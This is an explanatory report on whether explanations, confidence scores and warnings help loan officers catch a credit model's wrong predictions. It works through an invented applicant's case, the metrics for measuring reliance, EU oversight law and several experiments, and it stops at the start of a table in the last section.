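# Do explanations and warnings help people catch a credit model's wrong predictions?

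## What does a credit model get wrong, and what is the person beside it meant to do?

Credit scoring uses what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate whether they will repay. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe it as a response to an old imbalance in lending, where the bank cannot readily tell whether a borrower is willing and able to repay. Traditional scoring relied on relatively few facts, such as income, employment history and repayment record. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to past borrowers' records, and they can also draw on transactions and other digital traces. The term "credit model" covers both traditional and newer systems.

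Some lenders let the model decide alone. Others have a person, usually a loan officer, read the model's recommendation and make the final decision. These lenders expect the officer to catch the model's mistakes, and researchers have tested whether explanations of the prediction, confidence figures, warnings, or advice from experienced lenders help. How much any of these aids can help depends first on the kind of mistake the model makes.

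### From application to decision

In an invented case, Elena Marin, who moved to the country three years ago, asks a bank for €12,000 to buy a used car. Her file shows a yearly income of €31,000, nine months in her current job and two late payments in the past two years. She is using 68 per cent of the credit available on her cards.

The bank's model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It assigns a number to each fact, adds the numbers up and converts the sum into a probability. The sum starts at −2.4, the score of a reference applicant with typical figures and no late payments. Elena's card use adds 0.7, each of her two late payments adds 0.25, and her short time in the job adds 0.3. Her income, which is somewhat above typical, subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.2, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts into a 23 per cent risk of default (failure to repay). The reference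 applicant's risk is about 8 per cent.

To turn a probability into a recommendation, the bank needs a cut-off, which it can base on expected profit and loss. Suppose it earns €1,500 on a loan of this size when the borrower repays and loses €6,000 when the borrower defaults. It breaks even when 6,000 × risk equals 1,500 × (1 − risk), which gives a cut-off of 20 per cent. Elena's risk is three percentage points above that, so the system recommends rejection. Real lenders set their own criteria, and the risk of missed payments is likely to be only one of them, according to *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025).

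The loan officer can then follow the recommendation or override it. Two errors are possible. The bank may approve a borrower who then defaults, which costs it €6,000, or reject someone who would have repaid, which costs it €1,500 in lost earnings and leaves the applicant without the car. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. At 25 per cent, the bank would approve Elena and everyone like her, so it would make fewer mistaken rejections but take on more defaults. A default appears in the bank's accounts, but a mistaken rejection usually goes unnoticed because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

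### Four sources of a wrong prediction

A credit model can make a wrong prediction because its input data is wrong. Suppose one of Elena's two late payments belongs to another customer with a similar name. Without it, her score falls to −1.45 and her risk to 19 per cent, and the recommendation changes to approval. The model's arithmetic was correct, but the record was false. An officer can find this kind of error by comparing the file with a bank statement or by asking Elena, because there is a fact to check.

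A model with **flawed logic** handles the data badly even though every entry in the file is correct. For example, Elena has declared €9,000 in savings, but the model gives savings no weight. Belton and colleagues used errors of this type in their trial, including a model that rejected a high earner solely because of a debt-collection record. The officer has no document to check the screen against, so they must judge the model's reasoning using their own view of what makes people default.

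That view may be mistaken. Savings might add little once the model has taken card use and late payments into account, and leaving them out would then be harmless. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that are easy to confuse: why the system denied someone credit, and why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from proxies, which are facts that tend to accompany the real causes of default. An odd-looking reason is therefore weak evidence of a wrong prediction, and an officer who overrides every recommendation with such a reason will reject good ones as well as bad.

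A credit model can be wrong because it lacks a relevant fact. Elena has signed a contract for a better-paid permanent post that starts next month. Her file is accurate and the model's weights are sensible, but its estimate of 23 per cent overstates her risk because no field on the form records future employment. The officer learns of the contract by telephone. Access to such information is the clearest advantage a person can have over a model. The same call could instead reveal that her risk is higher than the model estimates, for example because her employer is about to close her department.

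**Plain chance.** Suppose finally that the file is correct, the model is sound and nobody knows anything else that bears on repayment, so 23 per cent is the right figure. Of a hundred applicants like Elena, about 23 will default and 77 will repay. The bank rejects all hundred, and about 77 of those rejections are wrong in the sense that the applicant would have repaid. The policy is still right on the bank's figures, because lending to all hundred would earn €115,500 from those who repay and lose €138,000 on those who default. Chance also produces wrong approvals. When the bank approves a hundred reference applicants at 8 per cent risk, about eight default.

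No reviewer can catch these errors. The 23 differ from the 77 because of events that happen after the decision, such as a car accident, a divorce or an employer's failure, so neither a closer reading of the file nor a better explanation of the model can reveal them. Chance also makes an officer's record hard to judge. An officer who approved all hundred applicants would have reversed 77 wrong rejections but lost the bank €22,500.

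The third source, missing facts, differs from the fourth, chance, in that somebody could have found the facts out. An illness that a doctor has already diagnosed is a missing fact, while one that begins two years later is chance. When a study checks predictions against real repayment records, the wrong ones come from all four sources in unknown proportions, and even a perfect reviewer would miss some of them. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know which source they are testing, but the task is less natural.

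### The aids

The table sets out the main aids, with the line that each might put on the officer's screen in Elena's case.

| Aid | What the officer might read |
|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation | Card use +0.7; late payments +0.5; short time in job +0.3; income −0.3 |
| Rule-based explanation | Two or more late payments and card use above 60 per cent: reject |
| Example-based explanation | Of the 20 past borrowers most like this applicant, 15 repaid and 5 defaulted |
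| Counterfactual explanation | With one late payment instead of two, the recommendation would be to approve |
| Confidence score | Confidence in this recommendation: 70 per cent |
| General warning | This model makes mistakes; check its recommendations |
| Case-level warning | The model's data include few applicants who moved here recently; take extra care with this one |
| Expert-knowledge cue | Experienced lenders worry less about late payments that fall around a change of job |

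The feature-based explanation of a logistic regression lists the actual terms the model adds up. A decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, is just as easy to follow, and its rules are the model itself. More flexible models often predict better, but they combine so many pieces of data in so many ways that no such list exists, so a second program has to estimate one after the prediction is made.

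The most widely used method for this is SHAP, which is based on cooperative game theory. It treats each fact about the applicant as a player and the prediction as the payout, then calculates how much each fact changes the prediction across many combinations of the others. These contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Bauer and colleagues caution that a positive contribution does not mean a higher value of that fact would raise the prediction further, because the contribution describes the applicant's actual value in combination with their other data.

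Counterfactual methods run the model again on altered copies of the application. One of them, DiCE, searches for several alternatives that would each change the outcome, balancing how close they are to the real application against how much they differ from each other. For Elena it might return one fewer late payment, or card use of 55 per cent instead of 68. Either change would alter the outcome, so someone has to choose which to show.

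An explanation from a second program can itself be wrong, and an officer who relies on it may then be checking a faulty description of the model. Martens and colleagues give the examples of an explanation that lists "employment stability" when the model does not use it, and of two SHAP runs on the same case that produce different lists of important facts because the program drew different random samples. Bauer and colleagues show how a lender could also make a sensitive characteristic such as gender look less influential than it is by choosing the background data that serves as the comparison group.

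The confidence score is easy to confuse with the predicted risk. In Elena's case, 70 per cent is the model's estimate of the chance that her true risk is above the 20 per cent cut-off. Other systems use "confidence" to mean the probability of the predicted outcome. The officer can see from the score that the case is close, but not what might be wrong with it. A case-level warning serves a similar purpose and may add a reason, while a general warning applies equally to every case.

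How much each aid could help depends on which of the four sources an error comes from. A feature-based or counterfactual explanation shows the officer the late payments, which could prompt a check of the record. A rule that never mentions savings could reveal the gap in the model's logic, and an expert-knowledge cue could give the officer a standard for judging that logic. None of the explanations can include Elena's new contract, though a list of what the model used may remind an officer to ask about what it left out. When an error is due to chance, they can only describe the odds accurately, for example by showing that 15 of 20 similar borrowers repaid.

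These are theoretical possibilities, and the aids have purposes besides catching errors. Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations of AI, including revealing erroneous reasoning and raising people's acceptance of the system. These two can conflict, because an explanation may make a recommendation more convincing whether or not the recommendation is right.

### What the law expects of the person

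The European Union's AI Act classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a score, based on payment behaviour and income, that supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. A credit agency's score counts even when a different company uses it to make the decision. Systems that only value collateral, or only monitor loans already granted, fall outside this category.

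The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the overseer understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 sets no standard for how often the overseer should succeed, so a bank could give its officer every tool in the table and satisfy much of the wording even if the officer accepted every recommendation the system made.

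Elena also has rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision can get a clear and meaningful explanation from the lender of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and in lending, other EU law already provides much of it. Bauer and colleagues quote the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles an applicant to human intervention when a creditor's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They also discuss a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A consumer had lost a mobile phone contract over a negative score, later obtained a very good one, and could not find out how the firm had produced the first. The Court held that trade secrecy does not give a firm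 an absolute right to refuse such an explanation.

The oversight duties do not yet bind lenders. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. A private lender's model already in service by the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some credit models may stay outside the rules for years. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing it but did postpone the rules defining the high-risk systems on which it depends.

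In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them. In the United Kingdom, according to Belton and colleagues, the FCA's rules do not directly address the explainability of AI, but its Consumer Duty requires firms to give retail customers the information they need to make timely and properly informed decisions.

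## How can one tell whether a person has caught the model's errors?

To find out whether people catch a model's errors, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone, what the model recommended and which answer was right. When a model recommends rejecting a loan applicant and the loan officer rejects her, the officer may have followed the model or may have meant to reject her all along. The bank's records show the same decision either way. If the officer approves her instead, the bank can see that the officer overrode the model, but the override corrects an error only if she repays the loan.

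### Deciding twice

In most experiments, each participant reads an application and decides without help, then sees the model's recommendation, with or without an explanation or another aid, and decides again. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this two-stage design.

The first decision reveals where the person and the model disagreed to begin with. Two ratios, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, summarise what happened next. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often the person accepts a correction from the model, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often the person withstands a wrong prediction:

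RAIR = switches to the model's right answer ÷ cases where the person was at first wrong and the model right

RSR = right answers kept against the model ÷ cases where the person was at first right and the model wrong

Suppose the officer first wanted to approve Elena's loan, the model recommends rejection, and Elena would have repaid. RSR goes up if the officer sticks to approval and down if the officer switches to rejection.

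RSR is the ratio relevant to catching errors, but it has to be read together with RAIR. An officer who never changes an answer has an RSR of 1 without detecting any errors, and a RAIR of 0. An officer who adopts the model's answer at random in 40 per cent of disagreements will have, on average, a RAIR of 0.40 and an RSR of 0.60. The two ratios add up to 1 on average for anyone who switches at random, so only a sum above 1 suggests that the person can tell wrong predictions from right ones.

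The two-stage design may change what people do, since they may stick to an answer they have already given. It also differs from many workplaces, where the recommendation arrives with the case and nobody records a first opinion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, re-analysed an image-classification experiment that used both one-stage and two-stage designs. People who decided twice followed the AI less often, and were less accurate, than people who saw the image and the AI's answer together. A one-stage experiment avoids this problem but cannot show whether someone who accepted a wrong recommendation would otherwise have answered correctly or had already made the same mistake.

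### How accuracy and agreement hide missed errors

Only nine of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported RSR. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the model, but both measures can rise while people catch fewer of the model's errors.

A model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer working alone is right on 55 of those 80, and on 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. Assume that the officer reconsiders only when the model disagrees. The 55 loans on which both are right then stay right, and the 10 on which both are wrong stay wrong. That leaves 25 loans on which the model could correct the officer and 10 on which the officer could correct the model, so out of 100:

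final accuracy = 55 + 25 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

Now the bank adds an explanation to the screen. RAIR rises from 0.35 to 0.60 and RSR falls from 0.60 to 0.25. The table gives the averages per 100 loans.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the model | 77.75 | 87.5 |
| Final decisions that are right | 69.75 | 72.5 |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 6 | 2.5 |
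| Right predictions overridden | 16.25 | 10 |

The explanation raises the officer's accuracy because switching to the model's answer helps on 25 loans and hurts on only 10. But the officer now catches fewer than half as many errors as before, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The sums of the two ratios, 0.95 and 0.85, are both below 1, so there is no sign that the officer could recognize the model's mistakes. Even without the explanation, the officer caught six errors by sticking to first answers in general.

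How often a person agrees with the model doesn't show whether they caught its errors either. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a model that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who follows it in 7 out of 10. The person's final accuracy can be 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on which seven predictions they follow. In another example, two explanations each raise accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. With one, people follow only 30 per cent of the recommendations and override every wrong prediction, along with many right ones. With the other, they follow 90 per cent and override only correct ones.

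Real experiments show similar patterns. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that draws on several kinds of data, written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that people became better at spotting errors.

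### When an override helps

Every override of a wrong prediction adds one right decision to the model's total, and every override of a right prediction removes one:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

If all errors count equally, overrides therefore help only when more than half of them are of wrong predictions. In the example, 6 of the officer's 22.25 overrides are correct without the explanation (27 per cent), and 2.5 of 12.5 are correct with it (20 per cent). The officer would also get 20 per cent right by overriding loans at random. Accuracy improves with the explanation only because the officer overrides less often.

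Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of recommendations they follow, so it is highest when they follow all of them. Any aid that makes a reasonably good model more persuasive will therefore tend to raise accuracy, even if it doesn't help anyone see an error.

The one-half rule treats a mistaken approval and a mistaken rejection as equally bad, which for a lender they are not. Let L be the loss on a bad loan, G the gain on a good one and p the chance that a rejected applicant would repay. Reversing the rejection brings an expected gain of p × G and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. It pays only when the gain is larger, which means:

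p > L / (L + G)

For Elena's bank, with €6,000 to lose and €1,500 to gain, reversing a rejection is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment exceeds 80 per cent, which is equivalent to the bank's 20 per cent cut-off for default risk. The threshold for reversing an approval is much lower, because that is worthwhile whenever the chance of default exceeds G / (L + G), or 20 per cent.

An officer can therefore improve accuracy and still lose the bank money. Suppose the officer reverses ten rejections and six of the borrowers repay. Two more decisions are right, but the bank earns €9,000 from those six and loses €24,000 on the four who default. If the officer instead reverses ten approvals and three of those applicants would have defaulted, four fewer decisions are right, but the bank avoids €18,000 in losses and gives up only €10,500 in earnings.

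Participants need to know which of these aims to pursue. At a 23 per cent risk of default Elena will probably repay, so a participant should answer "yes" if asked whether she will repay, but "no" if asked whether the bank should lend. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best response, including how responses would be scored. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings in AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

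Hullman and colleagues also want researchers to judge a decision by its expected result rather than its actual one. Taking an umbrella when the forecast justifies it is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry. RSR computed from repayment records counts errors due to chance along with the rest, so a low RSR is partly due to how the loans happened to turn out.

### Can the person and the model beat the model alone?

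The model in the example scores 80 with nobody beside it, well above either column of the table. For complementarity, the officer needs 55 + 25 × RAIR + 10 × RSR to exceed 80, which simplifies to:

RSR > 2.5 × (1 − RAIR)

The 2.5 is the ratio of the 25 loans that only the model gets right at first to the 10 that only the officer does. At a RAIR of 0.60, the officer would have to keep all 10 of those right answers just to match the model. At a RAIR of 0.80, the officer would beat the model by keeping more than half of them. The officer's main weakness is hesitating to accept the model's good advice, and accepting more of it is the quickest way to improve the result.

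The more accurate a model is, the fewer of its recommendations a person can override without doing worse than the model. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a model is 90 per cent accurate, anyone who follows fewer than 80 per cent of its recommendations will do worse than it does. They also warn that complementarity can appear by luck. If a model is right in 7 cases out of 10, a person who follows seven of its recommendations at random has an 18 per cent chance of beating it. If a model is 60 per cent accurate over 100 cases, a person who follows 95 of its recommendations at random still has a 31 per cent chance. In a small sample, a person who accepts nearly every recommendation can therefore appear to be overseeing the model successfully.

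*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference on how often people achieve complementarity in practice, is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. It covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes from many kinds of task, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better.

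In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents keep this kind of estimate up to date by searching for new experiments, extracting their results and adding them to the pool. The paper estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This is larger than the earlier estimate, which gives reason to doubt that newer experiments have solved the problem, but the two intervals overlap too widely to establish that combinations have become worse.

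These averages explain little about why combinations fail. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give exact conditions for complementarity. If the person never changes an answer that the AI shares, only disagreements matter. Complementarity then requires the person to be right in more than half of the disagreements where the person's view prevails, and the AI to be right in more than half of those where its view prevails. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the first condition is enough, because it implies the second.

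They then looked at seven medical data sets in which doctors diagnosed cases alone, saw an AI's answer and decided again. The last three columns below are calculated from their published counts. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | RAIR | RSR | Overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 | 45 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 | 41 |
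| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 | 37 |
| Endoscopy: small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 | 48 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 | 60 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 | 74 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 | 69 |

The doctors and the AI achieved complementarity only in the last three tasks, where more than half of the overrides were correct. The doctors were also at least slightly better than the AI to begin with in those tasks, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

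Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the doctors fell short in the four failed tasks because they rejected too much good advice. They kept at least 85 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they were hardly deferring to it, but they also rejected between 59 and 84 per cent of the AI's correct advice when their own answer was wrong. The paper instead describes the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. RAIR and RSR add up to more than 100 per cent in every row, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to make up for the AI's greater accuracy.

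Neither RAIR nor RSR counts cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong. In the colorectal study, the doctor finished with the right answer in 245 of 1,371 such cases. The evidence is limited because five of the seven data sets used a simulated AI and the comparison across them is not a controlled experiment.

### What the person can add

A person can improve on a model only where the two make different errors. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces these differences to two sources: the person may have information that the model lacks, or may process the same information differently. The paper also distinguishes the gain that is available from the gain that people achieve. In the loan example, the model makes 20 errors, and the officer's initial answer is right on 10 of them. Choosing perfectly between the two sets of answers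 would give 90 right decisions out of 100. To correct the other 10 errors, the officer would have to reject an answer that both had reached.

Their first experiment tested the value of outside information. About a hundred people estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that used the location, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Half the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not use. The model's average error was $163,080. People who had only the model's information had an average error of $160,095 with its help, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. People who also had the photograph clearly improved on the model, with an average error of $148,009, although alone they had been much less accurate than it, with an average error of $200,510. The photograph increased the possible gain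 from cases where people's own estimates were better than the model's, and people who saw it also achieved a larger share of that gain, 45 per cent against 34.

A second experiment varied how people and the AI processed the same information. Participants classified distorted images with the help of one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on 27 per cent of the images, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people find hard, and its errors differed more from people's own. The final error rate was 25 per cent with the ordinary AI and 15 per cent with the specially trained one. How much a reviewer can add therefore depends on more than the model's accuracy.

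Elena's telephone call about her new job, like the photograph, gives a person information that the model lacks. An experiment that shows participants only the applicant data the credit model has already used removes that advantage, so they can catch an error only by noticing that the model has handled the data badly. Poor results in such an experiment do not show that an officer with a telephone would do equally poorly, and participants who do well cannot owe their success to facts the model lacked.

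### Why a bank cannot simply repeat the measurement

Experiments also tend to show people more errors than they would meet at work. In the three experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, the AI was right only 67, 57 and 59 per cent of the time. A practical reason is that if a model is wrong on 8 loans in 100, a participant who judges 15 loans will see about one error, which is too few to measure how well that person catches errors.

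Whether an officer's overrides raise or lower accuracy depends partly on how often the model is wrong. An officer might override half of the model's wrong predictions and one in ten of its right ones. If the model is wrong on 40 of 100 loans, the officer makes 20 correct overrides and 6 mistaken ones, and accuracy rises from 60 to 74 per cent. If the model is wrong on 8 of 100, the same officer makes 4 correct overrides and about 9 mistaken ones, and accuracy falls from 92 to about 87 per cent. An aid that helps when errors are common could therefore leave the officer lowering accuracy when they are rare. People may also behave differently in the two settings. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly accurate system and too little on a weaker one.

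Participants in experiments also often differ from loan officers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined used novices, often crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI. Experienced officers may know more about what makes borrowers default, but they may also have firmer habits.

A bank would find it harder to measure RAIR and RSR among its own officers, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity can only be calculated afterwards, from cases with known outcomes. A bank has those outcomes only for the loans it approves.

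When an officer approves a loan that the model recommended rejecting, the bank eventually sees whether the override was correct. It can therefore count the reversed rejections that turned out well, but not the mistaken rejections that the officer let stand, because those applicants never received a loan to repay. As a result, it has no denominator for RSR. When an officer rejects a loan that the model recommended approving, the bank cannot count even the successes, because its records don't show whether the applicant would have defaulted.

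Researchers can use past loans with known outcomes, but these records leave out the applicants whom lenders rejected. Planting errors in the model's predictions avoids that gap but makes the task less natural. A lender could also approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, to see whether they repay. At Elena's level of risk, the lender would lose an average of €225 per loan, and some borrowers would default on loans that the lender had expected to go badly.

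Ferrario and colleagues raise a further objection to complementarity as a goal. Any gain over the better of the person and the model alone counts, however small it is and however much time and effort it takes. An officer who spends an extra hour on each file to correct one more loan in a thousand would meet the definition, but a lender would have to weigh those hours against the money saved.

Missing outcomes also affect learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis according to whether participants found out if their decisions had been right. When they did, explanations were associated with people and AI together outperforming either alone. When they did not, explanations were associated with the pair doing worse than the better of the two alone. Because this compares different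 experiments, something other than feedback may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, lending is a poor place to learn when to trust a model, because loan officers hear about an approved borrower's default months or years later and never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

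## Do explanations of a loan prediction help people reject it when it is wrong?

Most laboratory experiments on loan decisions use a static explanation, meaning a list, chart or table that people can read but not question. No explanation of this kind has yet reliably made people better at rejecting a credit model's wrong predictions. There is weak evidence that counterfactual explanations help, but it comes from side analyses rather than from any experiment's main test. Participants are members of the public who judge past applications online for a small fee and a bonus for good answers. They usually see only facts the model has already used, so they have no outside information to check its recommendation against.

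### Estimating risk with a model's help

In an early experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the risk of default rather than to approve or reject loans. They trained a model on 206,913 loans that the American company Lending Club issued in 2015. About a quarter of the borrowers had defaulted. The model used seven facts about each loan, including the applicant's income and credit score and the interest rate. Its AUC was 0.71, which means that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer 71 per cent of the time.

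The 732 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read 40 short profiles and estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points. Each worked in one of six conditions of 112 to 131 people.

| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only |
| Risk score | The profile and the model's estimate |
| Default | The same, with the model's estimate already filled in as the answer |
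| Update | The profile first; after a first answer, the model's estimate and a chance to revise |
| Explanation | The model's estimate, with lists of the facts that raised or lowered it notably |
| Feedback | The model's estimate and, after each answer, whether the borrower had defaulted |

Each answer scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Someone who estimates Elena's risk of default at 20 per cent scores 0.96 if she repays and 0.36 if she defaults.

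People averaged 0.757 without seeing the model's estimates and 0.802 when they saw only its risk score. The model scored 0.823 on its own. Adding the explanation to the risk score made no significant difference.

The update condition, in which participants answered once before and once after seeing the model's estimate for each loan, did best, at 0.813. Their first answers already averaged 0.799, probably because they had learned from the model's estimates on earlier loans what a sensible figure looks like. By contrast, deciding twice made people less accurate in the image-classification experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed.

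Feedback lowered the average score to 0.779. After the first loan, participants began to answer as if they could be certain, and estimates of 0 per cent became 2.8 times as common. For an applicant like Elena, whose true risk is 23 per cent, an estimate of 20 per cent scores 0.82 on average and an estimate of 0 per cent scores 0.77. But 0 per cent looks like the perfect answer each time such an applicant repays, which happens 77 times in 100. People who get feedback on single loans may therefore learn to estimate 0 per cent even when a higher estimate would score better on average. In the re-analysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, however, feedback was associated with better results from explanations. Green and Chen did not test feedback and explanations together.

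Participants also reported how confident they had been and how accurate they thought the model was. More confident participants did not do better in any condition, and in the default and update conditions they did worse. Each person judged a different set of 40 loans, so the model performed better for some than for others. In the default and update conditions, people rated the model as more accurate when it had performed worse for them.

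Green and Chen found one encouraging result for explanations. They measured how far the model's estimate moved each answer from what people said without seeing it. Only participants with explanations gave the model's estimates more weight when those were closer to the outcome (p = .006). But the paper's abstract says that participants failed to do this under all conditions, while a later summary, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), says they failed "in all but one case".

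This is weak evidence that explanations help. Green and Chen ran ten such tests, half of them on decisions about releasing defendants before trial. A common correction for ten tests would require p below .005. In the pretrial tests, people with explanations gave *less* weight to the better estimates. Green and Chen also scored each loan estimate against what the borrower went on to do, so some of the errors were due to chance, and no explanation could have revealed those.

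### Adding a profit forecast

Overreliance is easier to count when the model recommends whether to lend. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study with 121 people recruited online through Prolific. The model, trained on 1.3 million Lending Club loans, used six facts to estimate the profit from lending and from not lending, then recommended the choice with the higher estimate. It was 85 per cent accurate, measured against an estimate of which choice would be more profitable.

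Each participant decided on 12 loans. The model was right on eight and wrong on four, with two mistaken recommendations to lend and two to refuse. Participants had already seen it make a mistake on one of three practice loans. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw how much weight the model gave each fact, and a third saw the profit or loss the model predicted for each choice. All figures in the table are percentages.

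| Screen | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 80 | 62 | 66 |
| With importance of each fact | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| With expected profit | 84 | 71 | 66 |

People who saw the profit forecast accepted more of the wrong recommendations. Their accuracy hardly changed, because they also accepted slightly more of the right ones, and there were twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones. Every group accepted right recommendations more often than wrong ones, but the gap between the two rates (the first two columns) was 18 percentage points without an explanation and 13 with the forecast.

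The pilot was too small to establish this effect (p = .14). With about 40 people in each group, the true change in overreliance could plausibly be anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly 20 points. Most of the observed increase came from recommendations not to lend, which people followed 81 per cent of the time when the screen showed a forecast loss and 71 per cent of the time when they saw only the recommendation (p = .08 across the three groups).

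Elena's case shows why such a forecast could mislead. At a 23 per cent risk, her loan has an expected loss of €225. If one of her recorded late payments belongs to another customer, the correct risk is 19 per cent and the bank should expect a profit of €75. The forecast then contains the same mistake as the recommendation, so people can't use it to check the recommendation, although a figure in euros may look like further evidence.

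The second group's explanation was also a poor test of whether explanations help. Jakubik and colleagues showed this group percentages for how important each fact was to the model overall, which were the same for all 12 loans. The percentages therefore could not have shown which loans the model had misjudged. "Feature-based explanation" usually means one that changes with each applicant.

### Four explanations and a confidence score

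Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation that do change with each applicant. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, most of whom had little or no experience of approving loans, and divided them into six groups of 48. One group saw only the application. A second also saw the model's recommendation, its confidence score and its overall accuracy of 83 per cent. The other four groups saw all of this and one explanation:

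- the three most similar past applicants, with the model's prediction for each
- a SHAP chart of how much each fact pushed the prediction towards approval or rejection
- an if-then rule, from a program called Anchors, that is meant to give the model's prediction at least 95 per cent of the time
- three counterfactuals from DiCE.

Cau and Spano trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a data set of 614 loan requests with eleven facts about each. The model predicts whether the lender accepted the request, so a prediction counts as wrong when it differs from the lender's decision, regardless of whether the borrower would have repaid.

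Participants practised on eight requests and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged eight more without feedback, earning £0.12 for each correct decision. The model was right on five of these eight. Cau and Spano included more errors than its 83 per cent accuracy would produce so they could study overreliance.

The researchers predicted that feature-based explanations would make people more accurate. Because they planned five tests of this type, they lowered the significance threshold in advance from .05 to .01. The improvements with feature-based explanations (p = .035) and counterfactuals (p = .015) would have been significant at .05 but were not at .01. Direct comparisons between the six groups also found no significant differences.

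The confidence score was much more clearly associated with whether participants followed a recommendation. The odds that they did were about 3.4 times as high when the model's confidence was high. The next table shows the eight loans.

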